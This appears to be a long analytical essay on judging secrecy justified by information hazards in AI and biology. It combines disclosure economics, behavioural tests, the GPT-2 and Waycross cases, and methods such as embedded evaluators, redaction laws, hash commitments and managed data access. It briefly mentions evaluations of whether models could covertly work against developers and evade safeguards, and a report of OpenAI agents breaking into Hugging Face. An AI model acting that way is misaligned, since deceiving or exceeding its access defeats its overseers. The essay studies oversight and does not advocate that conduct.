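In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, a listener should assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. For example, if every used-car dealer has an inspector's report grading the car from 1 to 5, and can show it to buyers for free, dealers with a 5 will show theirs. Buyers then know that a hidden grade is 4 or lower. If each grade is equally common, the hidden grades average 2.5, so dealers with a 4 do better by showing their reports too. That lowers the average to 2, so dealers with a 3 also benefit from showing theirs, and eventually only dealers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing their reports. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

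By the same reasoning, a researcher who could freely publish an argument that AGI is near, and doesn't, probably has a bad argument. But according to Duke University's lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025), this result holds only if listeners know that the holder has the information, they can verify it once they see it, and disclosure has no downside.

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure costs nothing. A company that publishes good news may also tell its competitors something useful. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* explains that when a company says nothing, investors therefore can't tell whether its news is bad, or good but not good enough to be worth the cost of publishing.

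Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains how managers can withhold even information that would move a company's share price without changing its future earnings, such as an earnings forecast. They can stay silent if investors aren't sure that they have a forecast. Some managers with bad news then get the benefit of the doubt, as Duke University's slides put it, because investors can't tell them from managers with no news.

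Hazard claims differ from both models. Verrecchia assumed that the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the news, so the companies with the best news still publish. But the danger of publishing a capabilities insight depends on how good it is. A trick that makes training ten times cheaper could do a lot of harm, while one that doesn't work will mostly waste people's time. Careful researchers will therefore be most likely to hide their best ideas, the ones a company would be most likely to announce.

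In Dye's model, people with bad news pass for people with no news. Someone who makes a hazard claim can do the reverse, passing for a person with a dangerous idea when they have nothing to withhold. Millidge suspected that some people did this.

Some innocent silences fit neither model. *Silence is Safest* mainly argues that people may keep quiet because they don't know what their audience wants to hear. An organisation might withhold a forecast of early AGI simply because it can't tell whether the forecast would impress its readers or put them off.

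People can also have an innocent reason to keep quiet about an idea that is probably false but would be dangerous if true, such as the basilisk. One participant in the discussion of *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* had seen onlookers think people gullible for keeping quiet about AGI designs, which nearly always turn out not to work. Another participant pointed out that even a false idea can do harm by sending people to look for something, as the supposed Northwest Passage did with European explorers. In all these cases, someone who hears a hazard claim would learn more by asking the person making it how likely the idea is to work.

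### How likely is a hidden argument to be strong?

How much a listener should infer from silence depends on how often hazards prevent people from publishing strong arguments. Suppose 100 people each have an argument they could publish, 50 of them strong and 50 weak. Hazards block some of the strong arguments, the other strong ones are published, and nobody publishes a weak one. If hazards block 80 per cent of the strong arguments, 40 strong and 50 weak arguments stay hidden, so a hidden argument has a 44 per cent chance of being strong (40 in 90). If hazards block only 20 per cent, the chance is 17 per cent (10 in 60).

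In general, let s be the chance that an argument is strong, and q the chance that a hazard blocks a strong one. Then

P(strong | silence) = sq ÷ (sq + 1 − s).

Since q is at most 1, this is at most s. If people hide every weak argument, silence about an argument is always at least slight evidence that it is weak, however common real hazards are.

But people do publish weak arguments, often because they don't know that they are weak. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* released a timelines model with several serious faults, and did so in good faith. If people publish a share w of weak arguments, the formula becomes

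P(strong | silence) = sq ÷ (sq + (1 − s)(1 − w)).

Suppose 80 per cent of strong arguments (q) and 60 per cent of weak ones (1 − w) stay hidden. That leaves 40 of 50 strong arguments and 30 of 50 weak ones hidden, so a hidden argument has a 57 per cent chance of being strong. The listener started at 50 per cent, so silence should make them more confident that the argument is strong. This happens whenever q is greater than 1 − w, meaning that strong arguments are more likely than weak ones to stay hidden.

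| Share of strong arguments that a hazard blocks | If nobody publishes weak arguments | If people publish 40 per cent of weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 17 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 44 per cent | 57 per cent |

Much of the disagreement about hazard claims may be about how likely it is that a strong argument would have to be kept secret. In biology, a strong argument that a particular pathogen could kill billions of people may be impossible to make in full without describing the pathogen, so that likelihood is high and silence is only weak evidence against the argument. A strong argument that AGI is near can often rest on public trends in computing power and test scores, so the likelihood is probably much lower, and a refusal to give any reasons should worry a listener more.

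The chance that an argument is strong also depends on how often that person's arguments are strong. If only one in five usually is, silence raises the chance to just 25 per cent, even in the most favourable cell of the table. That increase counts slightly in the argument's favour, but it is hardly a reason to rely on it.

w also depends on how listeners behave. If they are generous to anyone who claims a hazard, people who suspect their argument is weak have a reason to claim one instead of publishing. If they all do this, w falls from 40 per cent to zero and the 57 per cent figure drops to 44, so the generosity is no longer justified.

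*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports on a simple laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many recipients weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

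The condition about feedback is the most relevant to AI safety. A used-car buyer soon finds out what the dealer was hiding, but a donor who trusts an undisclosed argument may wait years to learn whether it was any good, or may never learn. The players in the game could not say that disclosure would be dangerous, so the experiment doesn't measure how people respond to silence when they are given that reason for it. The reason might make them even more trusting, or it might make them suspicious.

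This arithmetic doesn't measure motives, so a listener needs other evidence to judge whether the caution is genuine. The scientists who withheld the sequence of the supposed new botulinum toxin were being careful, but their central finding was wrong. A company can also hide an excellent argument because it is worth money.

### Seven tests of the person keeping the secret

Behaviour is useful evidence only if cautious people and self-protective people tend to behave differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of genuinely cautious people would let a trusted outsider read their secret, and 20 per cent of self-protective people would. Either answer would then be informative without being proof, because a listener who began at even odds should put the chance of genuine caution at 75 per cent if the holder agrees and 33 per cent if the holder refuses.

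The most informative test is probably whether the person withholding the information accepts a vetted reviewer. One discreet reader adds little to the risk of a leak but can find the flaws in the argument. Someone who fears only a leak should therefore be fairly comfortable with such a review, unlike someone who fears criticism.

It is nearly as useful to check whether a laboratory also withholds results that make it look good. A technique for training networks faster is dangerous whether or not it flatters its inventor, so a cautious laboratory will withhold hazardous successes as well as hazardous failures. If a laboratory announces its successes and calls only its failures hazardous, it is probably choosing what to withhold by how embarrassing the results are.

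Danger also tends to be more limited than embarrassment, in both time and scope. Many hazards shrink as other people discover the same thing or build defences against it, so someone concerned about the danger can often name a date or an event after which they would publish. The danger also usually lies in certain details, so they can publish everything else. Someone avoiding criticism has reason to withhold even the safe parts, because critics could attack those too.

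Other evidence comes from what researchers give up by keeping a secret and what they use it for. Real caution can mean losing credit, money and the help of colleagues. If researchers accept losses larger than anything a critic could have inflicted, self-protection is a poor explanation. It is a better explanation when they ask other people to act on the secret, for example by citing it in support of a grant or a law. They then benefit from being believed without being examined, whereas simply preventing harm would require only patience from listeners.

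Asking whoever withholds information what type of harm its release would cause is the weakest test, because a vague answer can pass it. It is still a sensible first question. If a laboratory replies that the material would help competitors train larger models, outsiders can ask why that justifies withholding its budget or the results of a failed experiment.

Every one of these tests can give the wrong answer, in both directions.

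| Test | An innocent reason for failing | A way to fake a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Names the type of harm | Even the type would point people towards the idea | Say that the material "could speed up AI", which is true of almost anything |
| Withholds flattering material too | The failures are the dangerous part, as with a list of ways round a model's safeguards | Hint at brilliant results while nobly declining to show them |
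| Bears costs | Supporters trust the holder enough that secrecy costs little | Give up publications or grants that would never have come anyway |
| Accepts a vetted reviewer | Nobody has both the expertise and the holder's trust | Choose a friend, or show the reviewer only the best parts |
| Sets an end date | Nobody can guess when others will find the idea | Choose a distant date, then extend it |
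| Publishes what is safe | Harmless pieces may reveal the secret when someone puts them together, or there is no time to write them up | Publish a great deal of material that has no bearing on the disputed claim |
| Asks nobody to act on the secret | The danger is urgent and others have to act now | Never ask outright, but let listeners draw the conclusion |

The results are not independent, so multiplying them would overstate the evidence. If each pass tripled the odds of genuine caution, seven passes would raise them more than 2,000-fold, but one competent publicist could arrange most of those passes. The results also depend on resources. A well-funded company can hire reviewers and publish summaries, while a lone researcher who does neither may be short of time.

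### GPT-2

The tests are easier to judge against cases where the withheld material later became public. One is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and declined to release in full. The company said the model might help people produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It published a technical paper and a version 8 per cent of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review.

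OpenAI did well on several of the tests. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed specific misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. The company called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

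That date was for a discussion, though, not a release. The plan to publish larger and larger versions in stages came only in May, after three months of criticism. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, says the stages were meant to leave time between releases to analyse risks and benefits.

By August, OpenAI had arranged for four outside research organisations to study the full model. Cornell University, for example, studied whether people believed text the model had written, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. OpenAI also said its plans could change if one of these partners found something worrying or if people misused the version it had just released for malicious purposes. OpenAI released the full model in November.

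CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers at the time saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the model as a deliberate attempt to create hype, while people who worked on AI policy were largely positive. The digital-rights group EFF thought that OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not the decision was right, and warned that hinting at dangers without backing them up was risky.

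The researchers' suspicion had some basis, because OpenAI did worst in its handling of flattering material. It published record scores and impressive samples of the model's writing but withheld the model that would have let everyone else check them. It disclosed that its staff had picked the samples by hand, and said it thought they were fairly representative. But OpenAI withheld the model for only nine months and gave it to four university groups in the meantime, which would be strange if it were hiding a product that didn't work.

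In November 2019, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2, although Middlebury researchers had shown that someone could adapt the model to write propaganda for extremist groups. It is hard to tell from this how real the danger was. The danger might have been small, the delayed release might have prevented misuse, or people might have misused the model without OpenAI noticing, which the company acknowledged was possible.

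Five years later, Jack Clark, who had helped write the announcement, wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later, and so far with less serious effects than he and his colleagues had expected. In his view, they had imagined what an evil version of OpenAI would do, when hardly anybody else had comparable skills. Misuse became common only once the technology was very easy to use. He also thought they had done too few experiments. For instance, they had compared machine-written news with real news, but had run no tests to support the warning about impersonation.

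Clark is more believable because he was criticising his own work, and his account fits genuine caution about a danger that was further off than it looked. The tests can help identify honest fear, but they can't show that the fear is well founded. To judge that, outsiders need the experiments Clark regretted not doing.

The delay doesn't seem to have achieved much either. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Clark suspects fewer people would have copied the model if the company had just released it, because some did so to prove OpenAI wrong. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, a drop that no release policy could have delayed for long. Connor Leahy, later the chief executive of Conjecture, was one of those who copied the model. He announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but decided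 to keep it private after talking to the company and other researchers.

Towards the end, OpenAI had another reason for waiting besides the danger. Although other developers had released larger models after August, OpenAI said it kept to its plan because it wanted to give the AI community a test case of a complete staged release. That is a respectable reason, and the company stated it openly. But by then waiting could prevent much less harm, so genuine caution explained less of the delay.

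### The Waycross crash report

The other case reflects much worse on the people who kept the secret. On 6 October 1948, an American B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, during a test of secret electronic equipment. Three of the four civilian observers on board were among the dead. Their widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *US v. Reynolds*.

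The Air Force refused. A trial judge then ordered it to let him read the report to decide whether it contained anything secret, and it refused again. He therefore treated the government's negligence as established, and the widows won. The government appealed, and in March 1953 the Supreme Court ruled in its favour by six votes to three. The widows then settled for $170,000, about three quarters of their original award. According to ABA Journal, the court reasoned that the government could claim the privilege without revealing "the very thing the privilege is designed to protect". Defenders of hazard claims make the same argument.

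The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, and the daughter of one of the dead men found it in 2000. According to the press-freedom group RCFP, the records mentioned "secret electronic gear" without detail and otherwise described the negligence that caused the accident. The families went back to court, arguing in a petition quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the report contained "nothing approaching a 'military secret'" and that the Air Force had lied.

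They lost again in *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005), where a federal appeals court found an obviously reasonable way to read the Air Force's statements as true. The secretary of the Air Force had objected to revealing the aircraft's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance", a phrase that could cover the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment on board. The widows' own lawyers had read it that way in the 1950s.

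The ruling was narrow because the families could win only by showing deliberate fraud on the court, which the judges took to mean misconduct as serious as bribing a judge. The court did not find that the report contained real secrets. Aldisert listed a few details that might have been sensitive, such as the name of the electronics squadron and the mission's need for an aircraft that could fly at 20,000 feet. He added that, fifty years later, it was nearly impossible to know which minor facts would have interested a Soviet spy.

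That is a fair warning against judging old secrets by what looks harmless today, but it doesn't explain why a federal judge could not read the report in private. The Air Force failed the most informative test, and it withheld material that was damaging to itself. It did offer to let the three surviving crew members testify about anything that wasn't classified, at no cost to the widows, so the government was not trying to suppress every account of the crash.

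The Air Force also raised the secret mission only after the judge had rejected its first argument, which relied on regulations that protected its documents in general. This order suggests that it would have withheld the report even if the aircraft had carried nothing secret. There could be an innocent explanation. Lawyers often begin with the simplest argument, and an air force may want to keep all its accident reports private so that crews will speak frankly to investigators. Its sworn statement mentioned "flying safety" along with national security. But the Supreme Court deferred to the government because of the military secret, not because the Air Force wanted frank witnesses.

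### A secret can be both dangerous and convenient

The Waycross report may have contained a few facts that a spy would have wanted, along with many pages that embarrassed the Air Force. A real hazard and a bad motive can easily occur together, because powerful organisations handle dangerous things and also make mistakes with them. People who argue about secrecy often assume that they have to choose one explanation or the other.

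When safety and self-interest both favor secrecy, a useful test is whether the secrecy would end if the danger did. For example, a laboratory might find a serious flaw in its own model's safeguards. Publishing the flaw would help attackers and humiliate the laboratory, and either reason would be enough to keep it quiet. Once engineers have fixed the flaw, only the risk of humiliation remains. If the laboratory publishes then, its caution was genuine, even if the delay also suited it. If it finds a new reason to wait, the original danger was probably not its main concern.

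Outsiders can also consider each part of a document separately. The judge in the Waycross case could have blacked out the references to the electronic equipment and given the widows the pages about the fire. The Air Force would then have needed a separate reason to withhold those pages.

Information can be dangerous to publish even when the person withholding it has a bad motive. If a critic shows that a biologist is using secrecy to hide a sloppy argument about a pathogen, the pathogen may still be dangerous, and publishing the details to expose the biologist might do far more damage than the argument did. A real hazard also doesn't make the argument sound, so a listener can agree that the details should stay secret and still give no weight to the conclusion.

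### Applying the tests

The same tests give mixed results for the three main disputes about secrecy. The table covers MIRI's private research from 2018, the unnamed organisation whose secret timelines Taylor described in 2019, and the biological threat models that Thorstad asked about. "Unknown" means there is no public evidence either way.

| Test | MIRI | Secret timelines | Biological threat models |
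|---|---|---|---|
| Names the type of harm | Partly: its ideas might speed up AI, but it gave no steps | Passes: the reasons might help somebody build AI sooner | Partly: engineered pandemics, with no detail |
| Withholds flattering material too | Probably passes: it admitted failure, and left a solution it had announced unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bears costs | Partly: it expected to lose feedback and recruits, but received its largest grant | Unknown | Partly: one person accepted that Thorstad could not believe them |
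| Accepts a vetted reviewer | Unknown: the policy allowed it, but there is no public record of a review | Unknown | Fails, by Thorstad's account: his contacts declined review by government experts |
| Sets an end date | Fails | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publishes what is safe | Partly: some research and a short account of the failure | Partly: the conclusion | Partly: estimates of the overall risk |
| Asks nobody to act on the secret | Fails: it sought donations, though donors could judge its public work | Unknown | Mixed: some people wanted nothing from sceptics, while others sought funding or new policies |

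Counting the tests MIRI passes would be misleading, because some are much easier to fake than others. The strongest evidence in MIRI's favor is its admission of failure, which no outsider could have forced. The lack of an end date for its secrecy counts against MIRI more now than in 2018, because the projects are over.

The most troubling evidence on biology is that Thorstad's contacts refused expert review. But they may simply have been reluctant to let one sceptic choose the reviewers. It would be more worrying if they had refused every reviewer, including any they could have chosen themselves, and Thorstad's account doesn't establish that.

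The tests are almost no help with the secret timelines, because Taylor did not name the organisation. It therefore could not answer her, and readers can't look up what it published or whom it consulted. Her essay can't show that the organisation kept its reasons secret to escape criticism.

Organisations could fill in many of the unknown entries with a sentence each. An organisation can say whether anyone outside it has read the secret work, and what would have to change before it published, without revealing the work. A few may have good reasons to keep even this private, but for the rest, declining to answer these questions is harder to excuse than declining to reveal the work.

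## How can outsiders check a claim without the details being published?

The holder of a secret can let a vetted reviewer, an outsider they trust, read it and report on it without revealing it. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let such reviewers work inside their companies. Other arrangements rely less on one reader's judgement. A law can require companies to explain what they redact, a researcher can lock in the wording of a text now and reveal it later, and a third party can hold dangerous data and decide who may use it.

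### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore decided to show this information to outside evaluators, who would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR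 may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction hides.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. If no review appears, readers won't know whether SecureBio is still working or Anthropic refused permission. Anthropic told Reuters it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after this review.

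METR's earlier work on the same August report shows how a reader with access can add to the public account. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company had also written that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

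In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of only the public version could not have known how close that judgment was.

Outsiders have METR's reading of the evidence but still can't check it, because of Anthropic's redactions. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported some disagreement within METR's team.

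For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The October rules for embedded staff are narrower. McCandlish said in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the two projects are separate. How much Anthropic will redact under the new rules is not yet known.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The terms differ considerably between assessors.

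| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
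| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms are described in the most detail. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. OpenAI can also request delays before publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

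Under a further rule, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, but OpenAI wouldn't confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, readers would learn only that the company declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. They would learn more than if Apollo said nothing, but they couldn't tell whether the missing information was trivial or serious.

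In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read Slack, where staff message one another. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which makes it a poor choice for an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

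As thezvi observed, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted to. They have an obvious grievance, since OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. But one of them has relevant experience, having watched auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access.

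### Testing the danger directly

When a company says that a model is dangerous, an outsider can sometimes test the model without seeing the company's evidence. Suppose a developer says its new model could break into corporate networks without human help, but keeps its evidence private. A government laboratory could build a simulated network, have the model attack it, and publish how often it got in.

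The laboratory should also test an older model on the same network. If the older model always failed and the new one usually succeeded, readers would know that the test was hard enough that it could have contradicted the developer's claim. The laboratory could also publish what a successful attack cost without describing how the model carried it out.

Such a result could still be narrower than the developer's claim. If the laboratory switched off the model's safeguards and left the network undefended, the test wouldn't show how the model would fare against a company whose security staff were watching. An outside tester also needs the developer's cooperation to try an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

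Outside testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a company that knew them could train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that effective evaluation has to protect both sides' privacy, and that current methods do especially badly at protecting the evaluator's.

### What the law requires of a redaction

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish certain safety documents. Developers may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

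This rule makes it somewhat easier to tell apart motives that coincide. A company that had to write "trade secret" beside one gap and "public safety" beside another would give critics something specific to dispute, although it could often truthfully write both. A court or the state's attorney general might also later be able to check the explanation against the retained copy. The law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

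However, the company makes the redactions itself, and SB 53 does not require an independent reviewer to check each one. Outsiders may get only a vague justification for years. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that expert groups with no conflicts of interest and publicly known members check the redactions against the company's published policy. They would say whether the company had removed key evidence about risk and whether each redaction was reasonable.

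Reviewers can do part of this without a law. In a 2025 pilot review, METR tried to mark every conclusion that non-public evidence had informed, so readers could see which ones they had to take on trust. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company, then asked the company which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public version. Companies could withhold facts from the public version, but METR wrote the assessment.

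### Fixing a text before revealing it

A cryptographic hash can prove that someone had a text by a certain date, even if they showed it to nobody at the time. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can compute these instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

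Ines, the invented researcher with a trick for cheaper training, could use one like this:

1. She writes down the trick, her test results and her forecast, and adds a long random number.
2. She publishes the hash of the whole document somewhere that makes the date hard to fake.
3. When the danger has passed, she publishes the document. Anyone can hash it and compare the result with the one she gave earlier.

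The random number stops people from working out the document's contents by guessing. If the document said only "AGI will arrive in" followed by a year, a rival could hash that sentence for every year of the century and see which hash matched. A 128-bit random number multiplies the possibilities by 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, which is far too many to try.

Scientists did something similar long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a Latin anagram and revealed the solution two years later.

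The hash proves that Ines had this exact document by the date she published the hash. It doesn't prove that the trick works, that it was dangerous, or that she discovered it. She could also cheat by publishing hashes of ten forecasts, one for each year from 2027 to 2036, and later revealing only the one that came true. To prevent this, she would have to number her hashes in one public list and promise to open them all, so that people could hold any unopened ones against her. The hashes can still be left unopened, and critics can't examine the documents until she opens them.

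Software flaws suit this method because the need for secrecy usually ends once they are fixed. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found large numbers of flaws, most of which still had no patch. The company published hashes of documents about some of these and promised to replace each hash with the document itself after the software's maintainers had had time to fix the flaw. Readers could then confirm that Anthropic had not made up or improved its findings afterwards, but in April they could not tell how serious any particular flaw was.

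A hash can also support a vetted review. If a reviewer publishes the hash of the document they read, and the holder later releases the document, the public can check that it is the same version.

### Lending dangerous data to approved users

The longest-lasting arrangement so far comes from biology. Companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for sequences that encode dangerous proteins. In *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign such proteins so that they looked different to screening software but might still work. The researchers, several of them from screening companies, developed a fix before publishing. With the fix, the software caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences most likely to keep their function.

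Other scientists needed the data to check this and to improve the software, but publishing a list of sequences the software had missed would have helped attackers. With *Science*'s agreement, the researchers gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. Applicants say who they are and why they want the material, experts review the request, and those who get access sign an agreement on how they will use it. The arrangement provides for declassifying material that is no longer hazardous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

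Anyone can read the paper's findings, but only approved researchers, including ones who doubt the conclusion, can rerun the most sensitive parts of the analysis. That is the main improvement on the disputed botulinum toxin case, where withholding the sequence limited who could test the claim. A group holding data this way could still turn away a critic, but IBBIS has less reason to do so than an author defending a result. A rejected applicant can also at least say that they applied.

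The study used computers to predict which redesigned proteins would work. People with access to the data can check those predictions, but the data still doesn't show what the proteins would do in a laboratory.

### Who checks the reviewers?

A reviewer who shares the assumptions of the people withholding the details may overlook the same mistakes. AI companies choose who reviews them, and people who spend their careers assessing dangerous AI may be more inclined than most to believe in the danger. METR is funded by donors and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV, but the companies do give it free access to their models. METR could evaluate little without that access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

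The evidence from Anthropic is mildly reassuring on this point. As thezvi noted, METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research substantially, so it did not just find what it already believed. It also said publicly that the company's report understated the acceleration. But one episode can't show how METR or a less established group would behave if a finding threatened the release of a major model.

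Outside reviewers can also be given more material than they can check. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that employee-level access will bring employee-level volume, and that the independent researchers will spend most of their time keeping up. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' analysis as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026)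 also list limited access, limited information and short deadlines as reasons that outside evaluations lose rigour.

Adding reviewers makes leaks more likely. If people keep secrets as reliably as Conjecture assumes, even six readers would all keep a secret only about 74 per cent of the time. Attackers also target reviewers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents it counted as near-misses. In March, somebody stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

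METR limits the damage from a leak by sorting information into six levels. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) explains that only researchers directly involved may know about unreleased models, and that they refer to them by codename. This is sensible security, but a METR researcher can't easily ask an uninvolved colleague whether an argument makes sense. Reviewers who keep secrets therefore lose some of the same feedback as the people they review.

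Small nonprofits and individual researchers mostly don't have access to teams of outside reviewers, so a rule that treated every unreviewed claim as suspect would favour the richest organisations. Two institutes could instead spend a few days reading each other's withheld work, then each publish a signed paragraph on whether the other's argument holds up. A lone researcher could publish a hash of the work and ask one competent person to review it in the same way. That person may be hard to find when the secret is a capabilities insight, because the people most able to judge it are also the most able to use it.

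### Nguyen's case against explaining everything

Some philosophers would object to a duty of disclosure even where no hazard exists. In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts often act on reasons that non-experts cannot follow, since that is what makes them experts. If they must justify every decision to the public, they can deceive it by inventing a simpler reason while acting on the real one. Or they can limit themselves to decisions they know how to explain, which leaves part of their skill unused. Nguyen calls this limitation an intrusion on expert reasoning. He also thinks that small communities have reasons rooted in shared experience, which their members can recognise but struggle to explain to outsiders.

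This is close to Soares's claim that MIRI would have more insights if it didn't have to justify its intuitions to a wide audience. Nguyen's argument supports that claim better than the fear of a leak would, because it applies to harmless research too. He treats the loss of expertise as a drawback of transparency, but he accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, and he doesn't conclude that experts should answer to nobody.

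But his argument is about audiences who lack expertise. It gives a researcher a reason not to translate an intuition for the general public, and hardly any reason to keep it from another researcher in the same field. It therefore supports review by vetted experts over compulsory publication, provided that the holder doesn't define experts as people who already agree. The argument is less convincing when somebody uses the intuition to ask for a law or a donation. Voters and donors may be unable to follow the reasoning, but they are entitled to know that an independent expert found it sound.

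### Technical details and strategic arguments

Whether a reviewer's verdict is enough depends on the claim. A reviewer can run Ines's training trick and report that it cut costs tenfold on three models of a stated size. Competent people would mostly agree on how to test this, so readers need to trust only that the reviewer is honest and capable. The same is true of a software flaw or a DNA sequence, and it might have been true of some of the biological details that Thorstad's contacts would not let government experts assess. For claims like these, managed access works best when many people need the material, and a hash is useful when the danger has a likely end date.

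The conclusion that AGI will arrive within four years, or that an organisation's secret plan is the best way to prevent a catastrophe, is much harder to certify. Experts who see the same evidence disagree about such questions, so one reviewer's approval shows mainly that one expert found the argument persuasive. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, makes this objection to much of the current interest in auditing. She thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone simply to verify companies' claims, most of which are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge for themselves what it means and need to trust only that the evaluators are not lying. The scientists could also find out which evaluators are good at their work.

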